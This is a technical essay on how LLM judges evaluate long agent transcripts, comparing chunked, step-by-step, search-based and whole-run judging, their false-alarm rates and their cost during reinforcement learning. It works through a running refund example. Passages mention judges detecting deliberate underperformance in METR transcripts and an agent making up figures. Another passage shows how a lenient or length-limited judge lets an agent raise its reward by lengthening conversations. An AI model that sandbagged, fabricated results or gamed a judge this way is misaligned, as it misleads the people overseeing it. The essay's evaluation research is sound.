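A summary is easier to check if it points to its sources, as Anthropic's usage reports do. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) avoids model-written summaries altogether. Its software groups an agent's actions by task and links each one to the request behind it and the response it received, keeping the original text and its location. On 100 real coding sessions, seven of eight models were better at identifying the decision a user should check with this version than with the ordinary record. Most of the gains were modest, but they show that reorganising a transcript can help a judge without rewriting any of it.

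In the refund conversation, a link from "issued the refund" to step 31 would let the judge open the tool call and see that the money went to store credit. But if the summary leaves out the card, it has no link to step 4.

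## Is it better to judge a transcript in pieces?

Developers can also keep a transcript's original wording but give the judge only part of it at a time. This avoids overflowing the context window and often helps the judge identify the faulty step. But it can separate a mistake from the evidence that reveals it, and each extra verdict is another chance for a false alarm.

### Ways to divide the work

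The main designs differ in what the judge has in view when it gives each verdict.

1. **Separate chunks.** Cut the transcript into consecutive blocks, such as steps 1–10 and 11–20. Judge each block in its own call, then combine the verdicts.
2. **Overlapping chunks.** Do the same, but start each block before the previous one ends, so that neighbouring blocks share some steps.
3. **Each step alone.** Judge every step without showing the others.
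4. **Each step with its history.** For step t, show the judge steps 1 to t and ask only about step t.
5. **Binary search.** Show the whole transcript and ask which half contains the mistake. Keep that half and repeat until one step remains.
6. **Hierarchy.** Judge small units, then combine their verdicts into verdicts on larger units, for example from steps to subtasks and from subtasks to the whole run.
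7. **Search.** Store the transcript as files and let the judge choose what to open. Over several turns, ask it to look for evidence that it hasn't read yet.

Where a transcript is cut also matters. STITCH, the method in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), cuts only at points such as after a tool result or at a new user instruction, so that each tool call stays with its result. It also carries a running memory from one batch to the next.

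### How the refund error slips between chunks

With ten-step chunks, the customer's instruction at step 4 falls in the first chunk, the refund at step 31 in the fourth and the closing message at step 60 in the sixth. The judge of the first chunk reads the instruction before the agent ignores it. The judge of the fourth reads about a refund that went through, and the judge of the sixth reads a plausible closing message. All three would have good reason to pass their chunk, and no rule for combining passes can produce a fail.

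| Design | In view when judging step 31 | Instruction in view? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ten-step chunks | Steps 31–40 | No |
| Ten-step chunks sharing five steps | Steps 26–35, then 31–40 | No |
| Each step alone | Step 31 | No |
| Each step with its history | Steps 1–31 | Yes |
| Binary search | Steps 1–60, then 31–60 and smaller parts | Only in the first call |
| Hierarchy of step verdicts | Step 31, then the verdicts | No |
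| Search | Whatever the judge opens | If it opens step 4 |

If the judge correctly picks the second half in the first round of a binary search, it no longer sees the instruction and has to find the mistake among steps that all look fine without it. The search also always ends on some step, even in a correct transcript, so it can't detect whether there is an error, only locate one.

Overlapping the chunks helps only when related steps are close together. An overlap of δ steps guarantees that two steps share a chunk if they are at most δ steps apart. Guaranteeing this for steps as far apart as 4 and 31 takes an overlap of 27 steps. Chunks of 40 steps with that overlap would cover steps 1–40, 14–53 and 27–60. The judge would read about 171,000 tokens instead of 90,000, and the chunks would no longer be very small.

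Passing information between chunks takes less computation. *VitaBench* (2025), a benchmark of food-delivery, shopping and travel tasks from the Chinese company Meituan, uses overlapping chunks and carries forward any information relevant to a list of criteria. Its judge agreed well with people (Cohen's kappa of at least 0.81). But people write the criteria for each task in advance, for example that the user eats only vegetarian food, so the judge is given what to look for. In the refund conversation, the judge of the first chunk would have to identify the remark about the card as relevant without that help. DeFA, which also reads long runs in segments, has the same problem with its summaries of the other segments.

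### Whole log, step by step or binary search?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, May 2025) introduced the Who&When collection and compared three of these designs. The collection has 126 failed runs by automatically generated teams of agents, with at most 10 steps each, and 58 by hand-built teams, with up to 130 steps each. GPT-4o had to name the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, defined like the critical step in Qi and colleagues' test. The step-by-step judge read the log from the start and stopped at the first mistake it found.

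The table averages two settings, one in which the judge knew the correct answer to the agents' task and one in which it didn't.

| Method | Right agent: generated teams | Right agent: hand-built teams | Right step: generated teams | Right step: hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
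| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, and reading step by step worked best for naming the exact step, though no method was good at finding the step. On the hand-built teams, step-by-step judging beat whole-log judging by about two runs out of 58. On the generated teams, all three methods did worse than random guessing when the judge didn't know the correct answer, and a company grading real conversations usually doesn't have that answer to give.

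The ranking also changes when near misses count. For the hand-built teams, the shares of runs in which the judge came close enough were:

| Allowed distance | Whole log | Step by step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step | 4.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 step | 12.1% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| 2 steps | 19.8% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| 3 steps | 30.2% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| 5 steps | 43.1% | 33.6% | 36.2% |

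Whole-log judging was the better choice for a developer who only needs to know which part of a run to reread. One likely reason is that an early false alarm ends a step-by-step search. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps has a 55% chance of reaching step 31, and at 5% the chance falls to 21%. Consistent with this, all three methods got worse on longer logs, but step-by-step judging declined most steeply. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three scored close to zero.

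Combining two designs worked better than using either alone. The judge first read the whole log to name the agent, then went through only that agent's steps. It found the exact step in 12.3% of the hand-built teams' runs, though it used more tokens than any single method.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and short runs are no longer hard for current models. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of the successor collection, Who&When Pro, because models already locate nearly all of the errors in them. Runs in Who&When Pro average only 7.5 steps, according to *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which offers a harder test with 1,140 natural failures that average 156 steps.

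### Judging every span

Newer evidence for splitting comes from Madvil and colleagues at Deepchecks. Besides testing single-pass judges on TRAIL, they built a framework that judges each span separately. The framework scores model calls from 1 to 5 for following instructions and for sound reasoning, and tool calls for whether they achieved their purpose. A span fails if a score is too low. Other judges rate the whole run, for example on whether the agent followed its plan or kept repeating calls.

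The comparison below uses GPT-5.4 both ways.

| Measure | GAIA: single pass | GAIA: framework | SWE-bench: single pass | SWE-bench: framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location accuracy | 29.2% | 82.3% | 7.0% | 86.0% |
| Category F1 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Location and category both right | 14.6% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 63.8% |
| Logs too long to judge | 6.0% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |

The framework's location accuracy didn't fall on the longer SWE-bench logs, but every single-pass judge's did. Madvil and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is the evaluation method rather than the model's ability.

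That conclusion is a little strong. Location accuracy covers only the spans that a judge flags, so a judge that flagged only one obvious error per log could score 100%. Miscopied span codes may also have lowered the single-pass scores. The framework avoids this problem because its software keeps track of which span is being judged. The gain in category F1, which doesn't depend on those codes, is much smaller. Since the framework is Deepchecks' own, an independent replication would be valuable.

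Their own example shows what span verdicts miss. An agent had to find two airflow figures in a YouTube video, failed, and made them up. Annotators marked four problems. The span judges caught the malformed tool calls and the invented figures but not the poor search or the repeated calls, which are visible only across several spans. The whole-run judges caught everything except the malformed calls. One span judge gave the agent's final answer only 2 out of 5, but wrote in its explanation that the answer correctly represented the figures. A judge that can't see the failed search can mistake invented figures for real ones.

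Whether per-span judging would catch the refund error depends on what a span contains. A record of a model call may include the messages that the model received, and the framework can add context from neighbouring spans. If the customer's instruction is among those messages, per-span judging is close to judging a step with its history, but otherwise step 31 looks correct to the judge.

In a small test on MALT, a collection of agent transcripts from the evaluation organisation METR, GPT-4.1 mini judged transcripts both whole and in 20-message chunks. With chunks, it caught many cases of deliberate underperformance that it had missed in the whole transcripts, and it raised no false alarms.

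### Dividing the questions instead

Another option is to leave the transcript whole and divide the questions among several judges. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this at the data company Snowflake in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, where "GPA" stands for goal, plan and action. After software removed duplicated messages from the log, six judges each read all of it. They separately checked logical consistency, efficiency, the quality of the plan, adherence to the plan, the choice of tools and the use of tools.

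The six judges together caught 267 (95%) of the 281 annotated errors in 59 GAIA logs from TRAIL, and correctly located 241 (86%). TRAIL's single judge, given the same kind of background information about the agents, caught 154 (55%) and located 138 (49%).

Specialisation may not explain all of this gain. Six judges have six chances to notice each error, and Jia and colleagues also gave their judges one or two worked examples from similar logs. A fairer control would run one general judge six times with the same examples and pool its findings.

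The test also doesn't establish the false-alarm rate, meaning how often a judge flags a correct step. Jia and colleagues report precision for each judge, from 37% for plan quality to 88% for tool use, but the figures are consistent only if they cover just the 281 annotated errors. They therefore reflect how often a judge caught an error that another judge was meant to catch.

This design is attractive for the refund conversation because the consistency judge sees both step 4 and step 31 and is instructed to check every step against the earlier ones. In the test, it caught 95% of high-impact consistency errors but only 59% of low-impact ones. It still has to read the whole transcript, though, so length still affects it.

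A single call can also work well if the questions are specific. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried many designs for judging long runs on desktop computers and settled on one request for the whole run, with an average input of about 145,000 tokens. The judge had to state which subgoal each step served and whether the step completed it. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the final status of 94.1% of subgoals correctly, compared with 95.6% for a second human annotator, but it did much worse at recognising impossible subgoals. There was good reason to judge these runs whole, because each subgoal depends on earlier ones.

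### A judge that keeps looking

A judge that searches can bring distant steps together without reading everything between them. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, suspected that judges settle on the first plausible explanation of a failure and leave much of a long log unread. Their method, Continual Search, works as follows:

1. The judge gets the log as files, with tools for searching and reading them, and gives a first diagnosis.
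2. In each of the next three turns, a prompt asks it to challenge that diagnosis and to look for evidence it hasn't examined.
3. The diagnosis after the fourth turn counts as the answer.

As a control, the same judge continued from the same first diagnosis for three turns but was only prompted to reconsider. Each benchmark below has its own scoring rule, so scores are comparable only within a row. MegaRCA-Mix is a new set of 50 failed runs that includes configuration files and system logs.

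| Benchmark | Median log (tokens) | Opus 4.8: first answer | Opus 4.8: reconsider | Opus 4.8: search | GPT-5.5: first answer | GPT-5.5: reconsider | GPT-5.5: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix | 286,000 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL (category F1) | 100,000 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| TELBench | 39,000 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.182 | 0.212 | 0.242 |
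| AgentRx | 7,200 | 0.414 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.310 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
| Who&When | 2,400 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

Searching helped on the three sets with long logs and hurt on the two with short ones. GPT-5.5 went from 65 correct answers to 55 on the 126 Who&When runs. Raj and colleagues argue that the judge had already read nearly all of a short log in the first turn, so the repeated challenges only pressured it to change its answer.

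In one long run, an agent had to wait for a friend's reply about a calendar event. The judge first blamed the agent for giving up after three seconds. In its third turn, the judge opened the configuration file and a system log, and found that the agent had waited the full simulated time and the environment had never delivered a reply. Rereading the agent's messages alone would not have settled this.

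Searching a log over extra turns doesn't always help more when the log is longer. Raj and colleagues divided each benchmark into thirds by log size and found that Opus 4.8's accuracy fell as logs grew, with or without the extra turns. Searching brought no gain in the largest third of MegaRCA-Mix or of TELBench, though it still helped in the largest third of TRAIL. These groups are small, with about 17 runs in each third of MegaRCA-Mix and 11 in each third of TELBench, but the results suggest that a judge can search a very long log for four turns and not find what it needs.

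Some gains are also less reliable than they look because the sets are small. On TELBench, Opus 4.8 went from three correct answers out of 33 to five. The TRAIL result is more reliable because searching beat both the first answer and reconsidering alone in all four repetitions.

Extra computation alone didn't produce the gain on TRAIL. Taking a majority vote over four independent runs of Opus 4.8 cost $6.52 per log and scored 0.430, below the single run's 0.482. Continual Search cost $3.43 per log and scored 0.543. Voting can cancel out random errors, but it can't recover a passage that all four runs overlooked.

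*AgentHorizon* found that tools for finding evidence helped some judges of long desktop runs and made no difference to others. In the refund conversation, a judge that searches the transcript would have no reason to look for the customer's wishes until it had flagged the refund's destination as a possible error. Telling it to work backwards from each irreversible action would probably help more than telling it to keep looking.

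### How false alarms add up

Who&When and Raj and colleagues' benchmarks of root causes contain failed runs, so they barely touch one of the main costs of splitting. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share f of correct pieces, and a transcript fails if any of its m pieces fails. If the mistakes are independent, the share of correct transcripts that fail is

F = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

If the judge wrongly flags 2% of correct pieces (f = 2%) and the transcript has 50 pieces (m = 50), the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. At the same 2% rate, the refund conversation would have an 11% chance of a false alarm if judged in six chunks and a 70% chance if judged in 60 single steps. To keep that chance at 5% for 60 steps, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 1,170 correct steps.

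A judge's mistakes are rarely independent. If it misreads a company rule, for example, it may wrongly flag ten steps of one transcript and none in others. Because false alarms cluster this way, fewer transcripts wrongly fail than the formula predicts, but longer transcripts will still tend to fail more often than short ones of equal quality.

By default, Madvil and colleagues' framework fails a run if any span fails. They concede that a trivial formatting slip can therefore fail an otherwise sound run. Developers can instead fail a run only when the share of failing spans exceeds a threshold, count only certain types of span, or fail a run only when every span fails. The last rule suits fallbacks, such as three attempts at the same lookup where only one has to work.

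To compare rules, suppose each transcript has 60 steps and a faulty transcript has one error. Suppose also that the judge flags that error 80% of the time and each correct step 2% of the time, with each flag independent of the others.

| A transcript fails if | Faulty transcripts flagged | Correct transcripts flagged | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any step fails | 94% | 70% | 0.24 |
| At least two steps fail | 62% | 34% | 0.29 |
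| At least 10% of steps fail | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| Any failure survives a second check | 75% | 11% | 0.64 |

The 10% rule almost never flags anything, because one serious error is less than 2% of the steps. Averaging has the same flaw. If 59 steps score 5 out of 5 and the refund scores 1, the average is still 4.93.

The last row assumes a second judge that confirms 90% of the real errors and 10% of the false alarms. This method does best here because it reduces false alarms but can still catch an error that occurs alone. The row also assumes that the two judges err independently, which is optimistic, especially if they use the same model. But the second judge has few passages to examine, so a developer can give it more context for each.

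For the any-failure rule, discrimination is

D = (r − f) · (1 − f)ᵐ⁻¹

where r is the chance that the judge flags the faulty piece. If the instruction is out of view and the judge is as likely to flag a refund to store credit as one to the card, then r = f and D = 0. In that case, no choice of f or m will help, and the only remedy is to put the instruction back in view.

Criteria that need to be met only once have the opposite problem. In *VitaBench*, once the judge marks a criterion as satisfied in any window, the mark is permanent. If the judge wrongly accepts an unmet criterion in 2% of windows, it will do so at least once in 64% of 50-window transcripts. The last window of the refund conversation, where the agent claims to have followed the customer's wishes, is a likely place for such a mistake. A permanent mark also can't record that the agent first refunded the card and later reversed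 the payment.

### When earlier verdicts influence later ones

Developers sometimes judge many pieces in one continuing chat because this is cheaper than starting a new chat for each piece. The judge's earlier verdicts become part of its input. In AMEL, Temkit asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on pieces of code, forum comments and meals, either in a fresh chat or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. When the chat included earlier verdicts, the model's most common answer differed from its answer in a fresh chat in 15.3% of test conditions. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the models didn't always repeat their answers even in fresh chats.

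The effect was about twice as large for items on which a model was already unsure as for items it always answered the same way. Borderline steps, where a careful verdict matters most, would therefore be affected most.

Earlier verdicts also affect a judge more than other earlier text does. When Temkit replaced 50 balanced verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, the average shift on code reviews fell from 0.30 to 0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 for Llama 3.2 3B.

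The direction of the shift is less certain. Temkit describes models as shifting towards the history's majority answer and, overall, towards "no". But under the paper's own formula, the scores mean that models answered "yes" more often even after mostly negative histories, and the measured probabilities of a "yes" also indicate this. A developer should therefore expect some distortion but not assume that it will make the judge stricter.

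Temkit recommends a fresh chat for each item. Pisupati and colleagues followed this practice in their support-transcript data, where the judge of each step saw none of the earlier verdicts. But the steps of a transcript are related, unlike Temkit's items. Whether the message at step 60 is true depends on what happened at step 31, so a judge of the last chunk needs some information from the others.

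A sensible compromise is to pass on facts with their step numbers but leave out the verdicts. The judge of steps 31–40 would then read that the customer asked at step 4 for a refund to her original card, but not that the first 30 steps had received a passing verdict.

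## What does it cost to judge long trajectories during training?

Step-by-step judging, voting and repeated searching all require a judge to read a transcript more than once. That may be practical for an evaluation of a few hundred runs, but reinforcement learning generates hundreds of new runs for every update to the agent, and the judge has to evaluate each one.

As in the simpler update rule given earlier, each reward counts only relative to the other attempts at the same task. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, also divides the difference by the standard deviation, giving attempt i the weight

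Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. An attempt without a reward can't enter the comparison.

### The bill for one update

With B tasks, G attempts at each and transcripts of L tokens, a single-pass judge reads B · G · L tokens per update. For 64 tasks, 8 attempts at each and 90,000-token transcripts, that is about 46 million tokens.

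Judging each step with its history costs much more. If each step has s tokens, the verdict on step t takes s · t tokens of reading. Over T steps, the total is

s(1 + 2 + … + T) = sT(T + 1) / 2

For the refund transcript, which has 60 steps of 1,500 tokens, per-step judging takes 2.7 million tokens. A single pass takes sT tokens, so per-step judging takes (T + 1) / 2 times as many, or 30.5 times as many here. Doubling the number of steps doubles the tokens needed for a single pass but roughly quadruples those needed for per-step judging.

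GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. The table gives the input cost of judging all 512 attempts, excluding the judge's instructions.

| Design | Input tokens per update | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 46 million | $369 | $92 |
| Each step with its history | 1.4 billion | $11,244 | $2,811 |
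| The same, with caching | 1.4 billion, mostly reused | $1,005 | $251 |

A training run of 100 updates would cost about $37,000 with Astra in a single pass and $1.1 million with uncached per-step judging.

### Reusing the processed prefix

The last row of the table relies on prefix caching. Because a transformer reads in one direction, its internal representation of steps 1 to 30 stays the same whatever comes next. A provider can store that representation and charge less when a later request begins with the same text.

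Astra's rate is $10 per million tokens for storing text for 30 minutes and $0.40 for reusing it, or 1.25 and 0.05 times the normal input price. When the judge moves on to step t, only that step is new. With an input price of p per token, a storage multiplier of w and a reuse multiplier of ρ, judging every step costs

p · s · [wT + ρT(T − 1) / 2]

With caching, the refund transcript costs $0.90 for storage and $1.06 for reuse, a total of $1.96. Without caching, it would cost $21.96. A single pass costs $0.72, so caching reduces the total from 30.5 times the cost of a single pass to 2.7 times. The reuse cost still grows with the square of T, and at 200 steps the ratio rises to 6.2.

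Other providers have similar schemes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has the same $8 input price but charges $0.20 per million reused tokens. With the 1.25 storage multiplier from Anthropic's *Pricing*, judging the refund transcript at each step would cost twice as much as a single pass.

To get these discounts, a developer has to put the transcript before the question, because stored text can be reused only up to the first change in the prompt. Later calls also have to come before the stored text expires, which takes five minutes or an hour at Anthropic, depending on the price paid. Each call can still be a new chat, as Temkit recommends.

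Caching also makes it cheaper to ask several questions about one transcript. Input for six specialised judges, as in the design by Jia and colleagues, would cost $4.32 without caching and $1.08 with it. Caching saves little when a judge reads each attempt only once, because different attempts share little beyond the task and the judge's instructions.

The caching discount doesn't apply to output tokens. If each verdict takes 500 tokens, 60 verdicts on each of 512 attempts add $614 to Astra's cached bill of $1,005, while one verdict per attempt adds only $10. Anthropic halves input and output prices for batch requests, which run asynchronously, but the delay may be too long for a training run that needs each verdict before its next update.

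### What training runs have reported

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on AppWorld tasks without using the benchmark's own tests as a reward. Each update used 16 tasks with six attempts each. The judge, GPT-5.4, wrote the criteria and scored the attempts. It was the largest single cost in the pipeline, at $1,607 for 100 updates, or about 17 cents per attempt. Attempts typically took fewer than 20 turns.

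Developers who run their own judge need more GPUs and time for training. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a judge that labels each round of a search agent's work. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, one of them reserved for the judge, compared with 8.8 hours on four GPUs without it. The paper reports a 33% increase in wall-clock time, but GPU-hours rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5.

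In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), each training step took 115 seconds, including 60 for grading and 40 for generating the answers. A smaller grader cut the grading time to 18 seconds but slightly lowered the trained model's final score. By contrast, *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generating attempts can take 70% of the compute when outputs run to 16,000 tokens. The judge's share therefore varies a lot with the task and the judge, and none of these figures comes from transcripts as long as the refund conversation.

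Language models usually take longer to write than to read. The steering agent in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) processed its context in about 0.2 seconds. It finished within 0.3 seconds when it gave only a decision, but took 30 seconds in total when it wrote about 1,800 tokens. A 90,000-token transcript would take longer to read, but a judge that writes a long critique may still spend most of its time writing.

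Overlapping some of the judging with other work reduces the delay but not the number of tokens used. *RollPacker* (2025) made training 1.18 to 1.48 times as fast by computing rewards while other attempts were still running. Wan and colleagues' judge starts even earlier. Two of its components write its text timeline while the agent is still working, so only the final stage has to wait for the run to end.

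### One rubric score for the finished run

The simplest way to avoid the quadratic cost is to judge each run once, after it ends. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, do this for coding agents. A model first writes a rubric for each software issue, with criteria such as which files the agent should change and whether it avoids repeating useless tests. A trained reward model then gives the finished run a score q between 0 and 1, and the reward combines that score with the result of the software tests:

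R = (1 − γ)q if the tests fail
R = γ + (1 − γ)q if they pass

Here γ is between ½ and 1. With γ = 0.7, failed runs score between 0 and 0.3 and successful runs between 0.7 and 1. A misjudged rubric can therefore change the order within each group but cannot put a failed run above a successful one. A company that grades real refund conversations usually has no test of whether a run succeeded, so it would not have this protection.

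Compared with training on test results alone, training with the rubric raised the share of issues solved from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion one. These gains are small for a benchmark of 500 issues. The agents also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue, which makes them less expensive to run and gives a judge less to read. Han, Xie and colleagues don't report what the scoring cost.

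One score per run gives every step the same weight, but a judge can identify the responsible steps during the same reading. In DRACO, the judge cites the steps that led it to pass or fail each criterion. A step's quality Q is the fraction of criteria that passed among those for which the judge cited the step, and uncited steps get the average. In a run with a negative weight, each step's share of the penalty is proportional to 1 − Q.

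Suppose the judge applies ten criteria to the refund conversation, each citing a different step, and only the criterion citing step 31 fails. Step 31 has a quality of 0, the nine other cited steps have 1, and the 50 uncited steps have 0.9. Step 31 then receives 1 / (1 + 50 × 0.1), or 17%, of the penalty. This is ten times its share under equal weighting.

Adding this step credit raised the share of AppWorld tasks solved from 82.1% to 85.3%. Gandhi and colleagues caution that better results don't prove the credit went to the right steps. The method also depends on localisation, the task that judges of long transcripts do worst.

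### Smaller judges

Gandhi and colleagues also replaced GPT-5.4 with the agent's own 27-billion-parameter model. It reasoned before answering and scored each run three times, and a criterion passed only if all three scores agreed. In a version that used less compute, it scored each run once without reasoning.

| Reward during training | Judge cost per 100 updates | Standard tasks solved | Harder tasks solved | Standard tasks solved three times out of three |
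|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | – | 69.4% | 49.7% | 47.6% |
| AppWorld's tests | – | 80.0% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1,607 | 85.3% | 61.5% | 72.8% |
| Own model, reasoning, three scores | $316 | 81.1% | 61.0% | 65.5% |
| Own model, no reasoning, one score | – | 79.3% | 54.3% | 60.9% |

Using the agent's own model as the judge cost a fifth as much and produced an agent about as good as one trained on the real tests. That agent fell further behind on consistency than on average success. Training with random rewards raised the standard score to 74.0%, so good judging doesn't explain all of the improvement over the untrained agent.

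A specialised small judge can do better than a general one. Wan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the outputs of larger judges, and it reached an F1 of 74.2% on whole runs. The same method with much larger models reached 74.9%, and a human expert reached 82.2%. Agents trained with the small model's judgments as the reward solved 3.3 percentage points more test tasks (standard error 1.15) than agents trained with the benchmark's hand-written rules, but each test covered only 12 to 24 tasks.

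*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) compared how well models built for making decisions and ordinary prompted models scored individual actions, using 462 runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. If a run had five milestones (the actions that mattered most), for example, the test counted how many were missing from the judge's five highest-scored actions. The specialised Decider v1.2 missed 36.5% of milestones, compared with 49.6% for a prompted Qwen model, and cost about 43% less per score.

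Developers can also keep a large judge and shorten its input, as LiteTrajEval does at about a sixth of the cost of AgentRx.

### Filtering attempts before the judge reads them

*LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the reading. It starts from a system that generates 16 attempts at a software issue and picks the best. With one agent, generating the attempts took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and checking them took about 1,050,000.

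In the original system, a judge scores all 16 attempts and discards half, tests narrow the field, and the judge's scores settle the final choice. LatentSift replaces the first round of judging with hidden states, the internal activations that the agent's model has already computed while working:

1. During training, the system stores hidden states from successful and failed runs, separately for reasoning, tool outputs and tool calls.
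2. For each step of a new attempt, it measures the distance to the nearest stored state from a successful run and from a failed one. Being closer to success raises the score, and later steps count more.
3. It ranks the attempts on each of the three kinds of state and keeps each attempt's worst rank.
4. It averages that rank with the rank from a small trained scorer and passes the top half on to the tests. The judge reads only what is left after them.

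| Agent | Judge tokens per issue: before | Judge tokens per issue: after | All checking tokens: before | All checking tokens: after | Issues solved: before | Issues solved: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 827,000 | 181,000 | 1,035,000 | 392,000 | 59.3% | 60.1% |
| R2EGym | 366,000 | 76,000 | 600,000 | 305,000 | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| CWM | 693,000 | 231,000 | 930,000 | 467,000 | 54.2% | 54.2% |

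The savings are large, but choosing which half of the attempts to keep is easy. On DeepSWE issues with at least one correct attempt, the filter kept a correct one 97.7% of the time and the judge 97.4%, while random selection did so 93.2% of the time. For R2EGym, keeping the attempts with the fewest steps worked about as well as LatentSift, with 47.6% of issues solved.

These results come from choosing one attempt to submit. GRPO also learns from failures, so during training the attempts that the filter discards would still need a reward. Giving them all zero would penalize correct attempts whenever more than half succeed. If 12 of 16 were correct, for example, the filter would discard at least four correct ones. The method also needs the agent's activations and a stock of runs with known outcomes. A company training its own model has access to the activations but may not have the runs.

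### Judging only a sample

Random sampling looks like an easy saving but doesn't help much with rewards. Suppose an attempt costs g to generate and j to judge, and a developer judges a random share f of attempts. A budget of M then pays for

M / (g / f + j)

judged attempts. This number is highest when f = 1. If unjudged attempts have no other use, a developer with a limited budget should generate fewer attempts and judge all of them. Sampling also removes comparisons. If one of eight attempts succeeded and the judge reads four at random, it misses the success half of the time, and the four failures it does read get equal rewards and teach the agent nothing.

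A sample is more useful for checking a cheap judge. GPT-6.2 Sol could judge all 512 refund attempts for $92, and Astra could judge 26 of them again for about $19. The total is less than a third of the price of using Astra for all 512, and comparing the two judges' verdicts would show whether the cheap judge was getting worse during training.

### How a short judging budget distorts the reward

Gandhi and colleagues' data suggest that this check is worth paying for. They had the agent's own model redo 60,689 of GPT-5.4's verdicts, with one call and no reasoning. The two models agreed on 89.4%, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 72.0%. The agent's model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed only 1.3% of those it had passed. Its rate of wrong passes, by GPT-5.4's standard, rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in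 the last.

Gandhi and colleagues regard leniency as the better error because it tends to narrow the differences between attempts' rewards rather than reverse their order. But it can still reward mistakes. Suppose four of eight attempts send a refund to store credit instead of the customer's card. A judge that catches all four gives the correct attempts a weight of +1 and the faulty ones −1. If it catches only two, the two it misses get +0.58, the same as the correct attempts. If it catches none, all eight get the same reward and the agent learns nothing from them.

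A limit on transcript length adds a different distortion. Suppose the judge catches 80% of faulty refunds in transcripts that fit within the limit and 20% in those it has to cut. A faulty run then earns an average reward of 0.2 if it is short and 0.8 if it is long, so the agent can gain 0.6 by making the conversation longer. Scoring every oversized transcript as a failure would instead teach the agent to finish early, even if it needed more steps to check the customer's instructions.

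The closest training evidence comes from *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a judge to write diagnoses instead of scores. The judge reads a finished run and briefly explains what went wrong or right. A copy of the agent's model, called the teacher, then sees this diagnosis and estimates how likely each of the agent's actions would have been. In a failed run, actions that the diagnosis makes less likely get a larger penalty. The environment's reward still determines whether the run counts as good or bad, and the method limits how much the diagnosis can change the weights.

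A good diagnosis of the refund conversation would connect step 31 with step 4, so a judge could not write one if step 4 had been cut from the transcript.

| Information given to the teacher | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Diagnosis by Qwen2.5 7B, 32,000-token window | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Diagnosis by Kimi K2.6, 256,000-token window | 86.7% | 78.1% |
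| The environment's response to each action, no judge | 90.0% | 80.1% |

Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's weaker results on WebShop, a simulated shopping site with long pages, to its smaller window, which may have cut off important evidence. That is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it, because Qwen trailed Kimi by more on ALFWorld, where the text is short (10.3 points), than on WebShop (8.9 points). Kimi is also a much more capable model, which could explain both gaps. To isolate the effect of the window, an experimenter would have to train twice with the same judge and change only how much of each transcript it reads.

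The last row is also relevant to cost because the environment's immediate responses, which worked better than either judge's diagnosis of the run, are already in the transcript. The two approaches performed about equally when the judge or the teacher also had a successful run to compare with. But in the refund conversation, the environment responded to the mistaken refund with a success message, so a judge would still have to find the conflict with step 4.

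## Do longer context windows and reasoning solve the problem?

A 1-million-token window could hold the refund conversation eleven times, and a reasoning model can work on it at length before giving a verdict. The model could still miss the error at step 31, depending on how it uses the text.

### Accepting, retrieving and judging

A larger context window only lets a model accept more text. Retrieving a fact from that text and judging all of it are separate abilities. The difference is clearest in the questions a developer could ask about the refund conversation.

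| Question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Where did the customer want her refund to go? | Find step 4 |
| Did the refund go where she wanted? | Find steps 4 and 31 and compare them |
| Did the agent make any mistakes? | Realise that the destination matters, then find and compare the two steps |

The first question tests retrieval, since its wording points to step 4 and the model can stop once it finds the answer. The last question requires an audit, in which the judge has no clue about where to look and must rule out errors throughout the transcript before passing it.

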